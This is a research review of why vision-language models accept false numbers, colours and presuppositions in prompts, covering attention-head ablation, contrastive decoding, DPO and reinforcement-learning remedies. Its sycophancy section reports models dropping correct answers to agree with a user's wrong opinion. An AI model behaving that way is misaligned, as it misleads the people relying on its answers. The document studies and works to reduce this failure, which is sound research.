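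### Describing one flower too many

In January 2026, Rudman and colleagues tested how LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro respond to false text. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. The images came from CountBench, a collection of pictures that each show a known number of objects.

They first asked each model, "How many [objects] are there in the image?" and kept only the images it counted correctly. They then asked it to "Describe the N+k [objects] in the image", where N is the true number and k ranges from 1 to 5. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompts mentioned four to eight. A simple program took the first number in each reply, ignoring negated numbers such as the one in "there are not eight waterlilies". A reply counted as a prompt-induced hallucination if it described N+k objects without correcting the number.

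With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mainly when it was too high by one. Above four objects, they accepted the false number in close to 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the error hardly mattered. The pattern persisted when Rudman and colleagues overstated the number by 10, 20 or even 50. In one case, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision accepted these extreme numbers less often than the other two models, but it still accepted most of them when the picture contained many objects.

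The filter makes this much stronger evidence than a test that includes images whose objects the model can't count. But one correct answer doesn't show that a model can reliably count the objects in an image. Before filtering, the three models were right only 48% to 56% of the time on pictures of seven objects, so some images may have passed the filter because of lucky guesses.

### Switching off the heads that carry the number

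Rudman and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible, using a method called mean ablation. A head produces one output vector for each token. If the outputs for T tokens are h₁ to h_T, mean ablation replaces every one of them with their average:

new output at each token = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

The head still contributes its average signal but no longer contributes anything specific to a token, such as the number at that position in the prompt.

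They ablated each head separately and measured how often the answer changed from the prompt's number to the true one. Ablating one first-layer head did this in 49% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision and 39% in Qwen2-VL. In Janus-Pro, the most effective head was also in the first layer, and ablating it did this in 31% of cases. They then ablated the top heads together, using the number of heads that worked best for each model, which was three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the others. The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind before and after ablation. The last row is 100% minus the two rows above it.

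| Reply | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting question: correct | 76.9 → 81.2 | 78.5 → 79.3 | 80.3 → 79.4 |
| False number in prompt: model repeats it | 42.6 → 1.4 | 56.5 → 3.2 | 64.1 → 10.2 |
| False number in prompt: model gives true number | 45.7 → 77.8 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 30.5 → 70.9 |
| False number in prompt: another number or none | 11.7 → 20.8 | 5.8 → 26.1 | 5.4 → 18.9 |

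Copying almost disappeared in two models and fell by more than 80% in the third, while ordinary counting stayed about the same or improved. The first row starts below 100% because it includes images that the models miscounted.

The invented details also disappeared. In one example, Qwen2-VL described 52 wine glasses arranged in 13 rows and 4 columns before the ablation, and two glasses after it. Janus-Pro had described four croissants, two side by side and two overlapping, where there were only two. The false number therefore shaped the rest of the description, including an arrangement that fit the number.

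The ablation didn't correct every copied number. In Qwen2-VL, copying fell by 53 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 33. When Rudman and colleagues removed ten heads from the model instead of three, the share of answers that changed from the false number to the true one fell from 67% to 3%. They attribute this drop to interference with the model's ability to generate text.

The same images appear to have been used to select the heads and to measure the effect, which could make the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new images. This overlap alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 56.5% to 3.2%.

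### Why shared heads point to the language model

Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same language model, Qwen2, but they have different vision encoders and connect them to Qwen2 in different ways. The same two heads in the first layer ranked first and second in both models, and the models shared five of their top ten heads. With hundreds of heads in each model, two unrelated top-ten lists would rarely have five in common.

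A head keeps its position when developers add an encoder and continue training. If each model had learned to copy while learning to use images, we would not expect the same heads to do the copying in both. The overlap therefore suggests that these heads already had a related function in Qwen2 and kept it. It also counts against explanations based only on the encoder or the projector.

The evidence covers only one pair of models, and both also learned to follow instructions about images, so similar training could have strengthened the same heads. A direct test would ablate these heads in the text-only Qwen2 and measure whether it stops repeating numbers from its prompt. The location of the heads also doesn't explain why the model didn't give the true number. Heads in the language model could copy "four" in every case, and the answer could depend on how strongly the image supports "three".

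### What the heads do

The simplest interpretation of the ablation is that the heads copy the number from the prompt, but they may instead help the model process it. If ablation made "four" unreadable, the prompt would in effect become "Describe the waterlilies in the image", and the model would count them itself. In that case, the heads would be part of how the model ordinarily reads prompts, and it might also need them to follow useful instructions such as "write four sentences". Rudman and colleagues tested whether the ablated models could still count, but didn't report whether they could still follow an instruction containing a number.

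The form of the answers is stronger evidence of copying in Janus-Pro than in LLaVA-OneVision. The prompts always gave the number as a digit. Before the ablation, Janus-Pro used a digit in 44% of its replies, and nearly all of those replies were wrong. Its correct replies almost always spelled the number out, as would be expected if the digits were copied from the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision spelled out most of its wrong numbers too, so it must have carried over the number's meaning without its form.

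Rudman and colleagues found no clear sign that a head that copies "4" attends strongly to that token when the model writes the number, though one might expect it to. The top head in Janus-Pro attended mostly to image tokens. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attended mainly to nearby text, and the same head in Qwen2-VL attended to a mixture of both. The term "copying head" therefore describes what happens when the head is missing, and its internal mechanism remains unknown.

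Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the search may also have missed some heads. They found that switching off one head's access to the image usually had little effect, because others could compensate. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. They therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

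Here xᵢ is 1 if head i is on and 0 if it is off, θᵢ is the head's estimated contribution, and b is a constant. This method found smaller groups of important heads than testing heads one at a time did. It also found no significant correlation between how much a head attended to the image and how important it was.

The two studies suggest that information from the image travels through many heads, while copying a false number from the prompt depends heavily on a few. The comparison is rough because Rudman and colleagues counted changed answers, whereas Kim and colleagues measured changes in the model's score for the right word. Testing heads one at a time could also miss copying heads whose work other heads can take over.

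### The same heads and false colours

Rudman and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found in the counting test carry only numbers. They ablated those heads and used prompts that named the wrong colour for an object, such as "Describe the purple banana" for a picture of a yellow one. The table gives the percentage of replies before and after the ablation.

| Reply | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
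|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false colour | 99.0 → 4.8 | 79.7 → 20.3 | 85.2 → 44.6 |
| Gives the true colour | 1.0 → 79.2 | 20.3 → 70.1 | 14.8 → 45.1 |

Most of the remaining replies named no colour. The large effect suggests that the heads carry descriptive details in general, though less completely in Janus-Pro. The test used different images, so it also checks how the researchers selected the heads.

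Prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" are more ambiguous than those in the counting test because they leave out "in the image". Rudman and colleagues give that phrase as a reason for treating a false count as a hallucination. Without it, a model could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request to imagine a purple banana. Some of the 80% to 99% of replies that accepted the false colour may therefore reflect that interpretation.

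The corrected answers are ambiguous too. If the pictures showed objects in their usual colours, as in the banana example, a model that no longer received "purple" from the prompt could answer "yellow" from its language prior. The counting test is better evidence that the models go back to using the image, because nothing about waterlilies in general suggests there are three.

The ablation also changed the models' replies in different ways. Afterwards, Qwen2-VL more often kept the prompt's word order and corrected the colour, as in "The yellow banana", while LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro more often rephrased the description. At least in Qwen2-VL, the ablation therefore removed the false detail but not the influence of the prompt's structure.

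### Copying and confidence

The models copied the prompt more when their own counts were less certain. On the plain counting question, they gave the true number a high probability for pictures of up to four objects. With five or more, that probability fell and the probabilities of nearby numbers rose. Copying also began to rise at about five objects.

Rudman and colleagues report that these probabilities correlate with acceptance of the false number at 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. They interpret this as showing that copying is more common when visual confidence is low. A positive correlation fits that interpretation if the probabilities are those of the prompt's number, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they are. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 14%, 21% and 1% of the variation. Low visual confidence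 is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, and could be the root cause instead of copying, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The ablation shows that certain heads are necessary for much of the copying in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Rudman and colleagues caution that the heads and the effects of removing them may not carry over to substantially larger models.

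### Attention to tokens outside the image and the question

Chan and colleagues studied a simpler kind of agreement with the prompt, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" 95% of the time on Winoground, a test with captions that differ only in word order, although only half the captions were true of their pictures.

Chan and colleagues moved attention in the late layers from the system tokens (the fixed text before the image) to the image and the question. The model then answered "yes" to 75% of the Winoground questions, and its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9%.

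They also tested where the extra attention helped most. On HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.5% when all of it went to the image and to 58.0% when all of it went to the question. Sending it to the question also worked best on three other benchmarks and about equally well on a fourth. These results conflict with the idea that hallucination comes mainly from too little attention to the image, but not with the idea that particular heads copy details from the prompt. Models need to process text closely for some tasks, such as noticing that a caption's word order is wrong.

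Part or all of the gain may come from a stronger tendency to answer "no". The reported Winoground figures imply that the model originally answered "yes" to 98.8% of the true captions and 92.0% of the false ones. Afterwards, those rates were 83.3% and 67.5%. The model rejected more false captions but also more true ones, which a higher threshold for answering "yes" could produce by itself.

Results on two other benchmarks fit this interpretation. On MME, where the model already said "yes" less than half the time, the same change lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8%. On POPE, it raised accuracy from 82.2% to 85.1% for absent objects that often appear with those in the picture, but lowered it for absent objects chosen at random. Chan and colleagues offer another explanation, that attention to the system tokens encourages the model to rely on coarse summaries, which are suitable for MME but not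 for questions about small differences.

Their intervention also reduced the average cosine similarity between image and text representations in the late layers, from about 0.14 to 0.09 across seven benchmarks. The "yes" bias fell along with this similarity, whereas Shukor and Cord had found that hallucination fell as the representations became more similar during training. The two results concern different kinds of error, but they show that greater similarity doesn't always accompany fewer errors.

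### A few influential text tokens

In *Taming the Phantom* (AAAI 2026), Ouyang, Wang and colleagues attribute hallucinations to a small number of text tokens. They estimated how strongly each text token influenced the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B by multiplying attention weights by the sensitivity of the model's loss to those weights. When the model hallucinated, a few text tokens, which they call phantom tokens, had several times as much influence as the average image token in the layers that process the image.

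Ouyang and colleagues blocked these tokens from influencing the image tokens and increased attention to the most influential image tokens. On POPE, when the absent objects asked about were plausible, F1 rose from 76.8 to 86.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 78.7 to 88.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.6% to 42.5%.

These gains are unlikely to explain the waterlily error. Only text that comes before the image can influence the image tokens, and in LLaVA-1.5 that is mostly the system text that Chan and colleagues studied, which contains no false claim about the picture. The phantom tokens could still weaken the model's processing of the image and make it more likely to accept a false claim later in the prompt, but the benchmarks in the paper don't test that.

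How attention is distributed within the image also matters. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) blocked text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to some of the image tokens. Blocking the 90% that received the least attention hardly affected accuracy, but blocking the top 10% cut accuracy by more than half on TextVQA, which has questions about writing in pictures.

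They then tried several masks for each question and counted it as correct if any mask led to the right answer. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.3% on CountBench and from 55.6% to 61.6% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Several attempts per question will produce some lucky answers, so these figures are an upper limit on what the masks could achieve. The results still show that removing attention from parts of an image can correct some answers. A method that increases attention to the whole image could instead strengthen distractions.

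### Contrastive decoding

If the language model leans too heavily on text, one remedy is to estimate what it would answer with less help from the image and then subtract that tendency. This is the idea behind contrastive decoding, which requires no further training. The model processes the question twice, once normally and once with a distorted input. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and the method combines them:

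final score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × distorted score

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Visual contrastive decoding distorts the image with noise, while instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector."

An invented example shows how this could help with the waterlilies. Suppose the normal run gives "three" a score of 2.0 and "four" a score of 2.5, so the model writes "four". With a noisy image, "three" falls to 1.0 but "four" stays at 2.5, because its support comes from the prompt. With α = 1, the final scores are:

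- three: 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0
- four: 2 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 2.5

The model now writes "three". But if the noise lowers the score of "three" only to 1.8, its final score is 2.2, and the model still writes "four". Contrastive decoding amplifies the image's effect on the scores, so it can do little when that effect is very small.

In *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) used 500 photographs to measure how both methods change attention in LLaVA-1.5. Both methods lowered attention to image tokens and raised attention to text tokens, and stronger distortions shifted attention more. This seems to contradict the view that models hallucinate less when they attend more to the image.

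This may not be a real contradiction. The paper calls the distorted runs "negative samples", and its method deliberately reduces attention to the image in the run it subtracts. If the shift was measured in the distorted run, subtracting that run would make the final answer depend more on the image. The paper doesn't make clear which run it measured, so the measurement isn't good evidence that less attention to the image reduces hallucination.

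The results for captions are a more serious problem for visual contrastive decoding. *ASCD* tested the method on three models, each with three ways of choosing the next word. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose in eight of the nine combinations and stayed the same in the other. For LLaVA-1.5, the share rose from 53.2% to 56.8% when the model always chose the highest-scoring word. Ouyang and colleagues also found an increase for LLaVA-1.5, from 47.6% to 51.4%. The same method improved the model's scores on POPE, so better answers to yes/no questions about objects don't guarantee more accurate captions.

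*ASCD* instead changes attention directly in both runs. In the first, it strengthens attention in heads that strongly favour text, aiming to give the image more weight. In the second, it weakens attention to the image tokens that receive the most. It then combines the two runs with the formula above. This method reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 53.2% to 35.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.2% to 24.4% for Qwen2.5-VL.

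Within a given model, largely the same heads favoured text for photographs and chest X-rays, but these heads differed between models. This resembles Rudman and colleagues' finding that a stable set of heads affects copying. But the two methods select heads differently. *ASCD* picks those with the highest ratio of text attention to image attention, while Rudman and colleagues' top head in Janus-Pro attended mostly to the image and would probably not qualify.

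One example in *ASCD* comes close to a conflict between text and image. LLaVA-1.5 is asked for the colour of an orange that looks blue in the picture. The model favours "orange" with less attention to the image and "blue" with more. Attention to the image can therefore overcome a language prior in at least one case, but the question contains no false description. The paper's main benchmarks don't use false descriptions either, so its results don't show whether the method would stop a model from describing a fourth waterlily.

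## The view that training teaches models to trust text

Rudman and colleagues found attention heads that copy a false number from the prompt into the answer, but their experiments don't explain why a model would learn to do this. According to the training explanation, following the prompt nearly always led to the right answer during training, so the model learned to do it without checking the image. This is compatible with the copying explanation, because these heads could be how the model follows the prompt.

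Training could teach a model to trust text over images in three ways. The questions in the training data may describe their pictures correctly so often that checking them against the pictures doesn't improve the model's answers. The model may have seen so much more text than image-text data that it uses words better than image tokens. And instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, may reward it for agreeing with the user.

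### Training questions that are nearly always right

People who write questions about a photograph usually ask about things that are in it. The text-only models that wrote LLaVA's training examples probably did the same, since they worked from captions and object coordinates, which list only what a picture contains. In data like this, the question "What colour is the chair?" is itself strong evidence that there is a chair.

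A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. The odds that an object is present depend on both the question and the picture:

odds after looking = odds given the question × (chance of this evidence if present / chance of this evidence if absent)

Suppose the image tokens are 20 times as likely to occur when there is no chair as when there is one. If 99 out of 100 training questions about the colour of a chair came with an image of a chair, the odds are 99 × 1/20, or about 5 to 1 in favour of a chair, so the model's best guess is to name a colour. If the answer to "Is there a chair?" was "yes" half the time in training, the odds for that question are 1 × 1/20, or 20 to 1 against a chair, and the best answer is "no". The image evidence is the same in both cases, and each answer is the best one given the training data.

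This view fits the results from HalluScope, where models that correctly said an object was absent often accepted a question that presupposed it was there. It also fits PVFH-Bench, where false presuppositions misled models most when the picture contained a lookalike, which weakens the evidence that the object is absent. Other explanations also fit, so the results don't single out this view.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined the training data behind OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo and found too few examples of negation and counting. They attribute this to how people write about pictures. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to give the number of people in it. A shortage of negation in captions is only indirect support for this view, though, because it doesn't show how often training questions presuppose something false.

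### False descriptions beside an image

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested how far ten models trust text that contradicts a picture. They took 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of websites, and asked each one with three kinds of added text. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote the first two kinds, a matching description that supported the right answer and a corrupted one that supported a wrong answer. The third kind was irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the model that the added text might contain errors.

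Their main measure covers only questions for which the model gives one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone:

text preference ratio = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the image)

The table shows some of the results for everyday photographs, in percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio with corrupted text |
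|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

Most models lost a lot of accuracy when given false text, but Claude Sonnet lost none, so vision-language models don't inevitably trust false text. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 percentage points, although its text preference ratio was only 29%. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text, and a false description can also lead a model to such an answer.

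Telling a model which source to use made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. The order of the inputs mattered more consistently in Phi-3.5, which relied more on the text when the text came before the image.

### How much text the model has seen

Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the training data. Their argument is a theorem about a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images. Under its assumptions, the expected error on each kind of data has an upper limit that includes a penalty for having learned from the other kind:

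- penalty on image data = N / (N + M) × C
- penalty on text data = M / (N + M) × C

C measures how much text data and image data interfere with each other. If there are 99 text examples for every example with an image, the penalty is 0.99C on image data and 0.01C on text data. The model may therefore handle text better than images, and favour text when the two conflict.

The last step doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem gives an upper limit on error, so the actual error may be lower, and a model that is worse with images won't necessarily side with the text when the two conflict. The theorem also treats training as one pass over a random mixture, whereas most vision-language models start from a language model that has already finished its text training.

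The results of the paper's own remedy are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the theorem. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, 200 of which had a corrupted description. With corrupted text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 82.7%. A thousand examples barely change N / (N + M) for a model trained on billions of words, but they do give it recent training on whether added text is reliable. The results therefore better fit the explanation based on misleadingly accurate training questions.

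After fine-tuning, the models also benefited less from text that matched the image. Compared with no description, a matching description raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 7 points before fine-tuning but only 3 afterwards. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the benefit fell from 13 points to 10.

Deng and colleagues varied the mix of data on a small scale by leaving text-only examples out of the fine-tuning while keeping the total the same. LLaVA-NeXT-7B then tended to reject text whether or not it was right. The share of text in training can therefore affect how much a model trusts text. The study didn't vary the mix in the main training, which would be needed to establish that the mix caused the original problem.

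### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measured it by adding an opinion to yes/no questions about images. Some opinions came with the question, such as "I think the answer is [answer] but I'm really not sure". Others came after the model replied, when the user objected and asked it to answer again. The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from those the model gave when the user offered no opinion.

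Pi and colleagues then replaced each image with a written description that contained the answer. Flip rates fell from 8.7% to 2.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 12.4% to 7.5% for GPT-4o and from 13.1% to 0.1% for a 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 model. They call this difference the "sycophantic modality gap", but it is a gap in performance between text and images. The comparison also favours text, because the description states the one detail that matters while a photograph contains many.

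Pi and colleagues suggest that models are less confident about images because they get much less training on them. To test this, they lowered the resolution of the images. At a sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rate rose from 18.6% to 22.3% for a LLaVA-NeXT model and from 19.5% to 22.2% for InternVL2-8B. These small increases suggest that uncertainty makes models more willing to agree. They don't show that the uncertainty comes from a lack of training, since the same result would also be expected if the cause were weak perception.

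Their attempts to train the behaviour away are more informative. Plain fine-tuning taught models to give the true answer when the user's opinion was misleading. A second method, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, taught them to describe the image and consider whether the user's remark was misleading or helpful before answering. The table shows the percentage of the time Qwen2-VL-7B changed its answer in each case.

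| Version | Drops a right answer when the user is wrong | Corrects a wrong answer when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 34.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Reflective tuning | 3.5 | 28.9 |
| Prompt to reflect, no tuning | 35.1 | 60.0 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model stopped adopting wrong opinions mainly because it ignored all opinions, including correct ones. Reflective tuning kept most of the benefit of taking opinions into account, but the written reasoning made answering about three and a half times slower.

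Training can therefore set how much a model defers to the user, but this doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning rewards agreement. To show that, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after instruction tuning, and Pi and colleagues tested only finished models.

### Familiar objects with altered features

Training can also lead a model to give an answer that doesn't match the image even when the prompt contains no false claim. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas-style logo a fourth stripe, and then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

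Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were right 100% of the time about the unaltered pictures but 17% of the time about the altered ones. In 76% of cases, they gave the answer that would have been right for the familiar version. On animals with an extra leg, they were right 2% of the time, whereas people who saw those pictures for two seconds were right 94% of the time. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which was right 31% of the time overall.

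Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered average accuracy from 17% to 13%, even though the name was correct. This suggests that a name in a prompt could make the model rely more on what it has learned about that kind of object and less on the picture.

The source of that knowledge is less clear. Nearly all photographs of chickens show two legs, so a model could learn to expect two from images as well as from text. Vo and colleagues also made grids in which one cell broke the pattern of the others. No training data contained these grids, yet the models were right about the odd cell only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. Models can therefore favour what they expect over what a picture shows even when the expectation does not come from text.

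Model size also has different effects on the two problems. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, larger models followed false descriptions less often. In Vo and colleagues' tests, however, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Larger models may store more facts about the world but also be better at detecting when a prompt is wrong.

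The tasks a model is trained on seem to matter more than its size. Moondream, a model with 2 billion parameters that was trained to point at objects, was correct on 74% of the altered animals. The comparison somewhat favours Moondream, because Vo and colleagues counted the points it marked, so it could not answer with a memorised number. But two Molmo models, which were also trained to point but could answer with or without pointing, scored 46% and 49%.

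### HalluVL-DPO as a test

If models accept false presuppositions because training rewarded it, then different rewards should make them stop. HalluVL-DPO, the method that Khayatan and colleagues introduced alongside HalluScope, applies this idea to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. It has four steps:

1. An image generator makes pictures, and an object detector checks what is in them.
2. The model answers each question with the help of a hint. A correct hint, such as a note that the object is absent, produces the preferred answer. An incorrect hint produces the rejected one.
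3. Another language model gives each pair a weight from 1 to 3. Near-identical answers get 1. A pair gets 3 if there is a clear contrast, such as one answer noting that there are no high heels in the picture while the other describes them.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

Using the model's own answers keeps the training close to how it already writes. Some rejected answers come from a second model, which keeps the object but changes a detail, so the model being trained also has to learn to describe real objects correctly.

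The last step uses a weighted form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −w × log σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here w is the weight, and r₁ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began. r₂ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to r₁ and r₂.

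At the start of training, r₁ and r₂ are both zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69w. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, r₁ − r₂ is log 100, or about 4.6, and the loss falls to 0.49w. For the same answer probabilities, a pair with a weight of 3 pushes the model three times as hard as a pair with a weight of 1.

Khayatan and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 samples, updating only the language model and not the image encoder. The table shows results before and after training, in percentages.

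| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScope: rejects a false presupposition | 5.9 → 84.7 | 58.0 → 82.8 |
| HalluScope: calls a plausible absent object absent | 58.5 → 81.3 | 85.3 → 84.8 |
| HalluScope: recognises a present object | 94.9 → 84.3 | 93.3 → 92.0 |
| CP-Bench: rejects a false presupposition | 0.5 → 73.5 | 19.2 → 75.0 |
| CP-Bench: accepts a true presupposition | 100 → 72.4 | 88.0 → 69.6 |
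| Captions with a hallucinated object | 53.0 → 14.8 | 37.8 → 19.4 |

The Qwen2-VL results are the best evidence for the training explanation. After training, the model's ability to say that a plausible object was absent had hardly changed, but it was much better at rejecting questions that presupposed the same objects, and its two scores were nearly equal. It could already detect most of the missing objects, and the training taught it to act on that when a question assumed they were present. Visual contrastive decoding, which involves no training, raised its score on false presuppositions by less than half a point.

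Both models also began to reject true presuppositions, as the calculation about the chair predicts. In the training samples, about a third of the questions that presupposed an object presupposed one that was missing, probably far more than in ordinary data. A model trained on so many false presuppositions should sometimes reject a true one. The average of the two CP-Bench scores still rose from 50% to 73% for LLaVA and from 54% to 72% for Qwen2-VL, so the change was not only a general increase in objections.

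The weighting sharpened this trade-off for Qwen2-VL. On CP-Bench, the model rejected 75% of false presuppositions, up from 63%, but accepted only 70% of true ones, down from 75%. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same for Qwen2-VL and fell somewhat for LLaVA.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In July 2025, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared three remedies in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*. They built a set of 20,000 questions that contradict their images. Some mention an object that isn't in the image, some give an object the wrong attribute, such as calling a green apple red, and some misstate how two objects relate.

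The first remedy was prompting the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned. The second was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 questions with correct answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received +1 for each one that matched the correct answer in meaning and −1 for each one that didn't. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the false claim.

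| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

These figures use GPT-4o-series models as the judge. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning, so its scores are less independent.

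Reinforcement learning worked best in every model, but its results varied more between runs. InstructBLIP's lower rate is not a real success, because the model collapsed during training into long, repetitive and irrelevant answers, and the average quality of its answers fell. The prompt helped two models substantially but made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse. It had no effect on GPT-4o, which accepted the false claim 57% of the time with or without it.

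Every question in this set contradicts its image, so a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues also ran nine other benchmarks, and Qwen2-VL-7B's scores barely changed on most tasks. The model therefore probably doesn't object to everything, but these results don't show how often it rejects true presuppositions, which was the largest drawback of HalluVL-DPO.

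Removing a fault through fine-tuning also doesn't show that the original training caused it. Fine-tuning could weaken copying heads that arose for another reason, or teach the language model to compensate for image tokens that it processes poorly. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pictures, include false presuppositions in only one copy's questions, and compare how often each copy accepts new false presuppositions. None of these studies ran that test on a model's original training.

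### Correcting the answer without retraining

A model can also shift from what it expects to what it sees without any change to its weights. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) put solved examples in the prompt before each question. For a question about a three-legged peacock, the examples might include a five-legged dog labelled "5" and a two-legged parrot labelled "2". The tests covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another.

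With 16 examples, the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 points on normal ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families all improved overall, with gains ranging from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B to 30.3 points for Qwen3.5 27B. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, so these smaller models may have hardly used the examples' content.

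Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They identified image tokens associated with the familiar answer, such as those that decode to "peacock", and others associated with the visible evidence, such as the legs. The examples in the prompt moved attention from the first group to the second. Without examples, blocking tokens from the first group raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 41% to 59%. Blocking the same number of random image tokens helped less.

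These results fit the idea that training set a default that the prompt can change, and they count against the idea that it left the models unable to use the image. The examples included normal and altered pictures in equal numbers where possible, so they also indicated that unusual pictures were common here. That could work in the same way as the false presuppositions in HalluVL-DPO's training data, and it had a similar drawback on one task, counting, where accuracy on normal images fell by 6 to 7 points in the two largest models.

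Earlier attempts were less successful. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one normal and one altered animal as examples, and its accuracy on altered animals rose from 10% to 25%. For o4-mini, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of its responses suggested that the labels might be wrong. Two examples may have been too few. Vo and colleagues also told the models to answer only from what was visible, which raised average accuracy from 17% to 19%. More specific directions may work better, since *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that directing Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL to particular areas of an image can remove the bias.

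Examples can't give a model an ability it lacks. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others. Their questions were neutral, so the study doesn't show whether examples would stop a model from accepting "the four waterlilies".

### When going along with the question is reasonable

A defender of these models could say that accepting a presupposition is ordinary cooperation. If a colleague mentions "my sister", nobody asks for proof that she exists. Conversation would be tedious if people challenged everything others took for granted, and a model trained on human language should behave the same way.

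The defence works when the user is in a better position to know, or when the wording can be read charitably. If someone asks about "my daughter's chair", the picture can't show whose chair it is. If they call a stool a chair, answering about the stool is more helpful than objecting.

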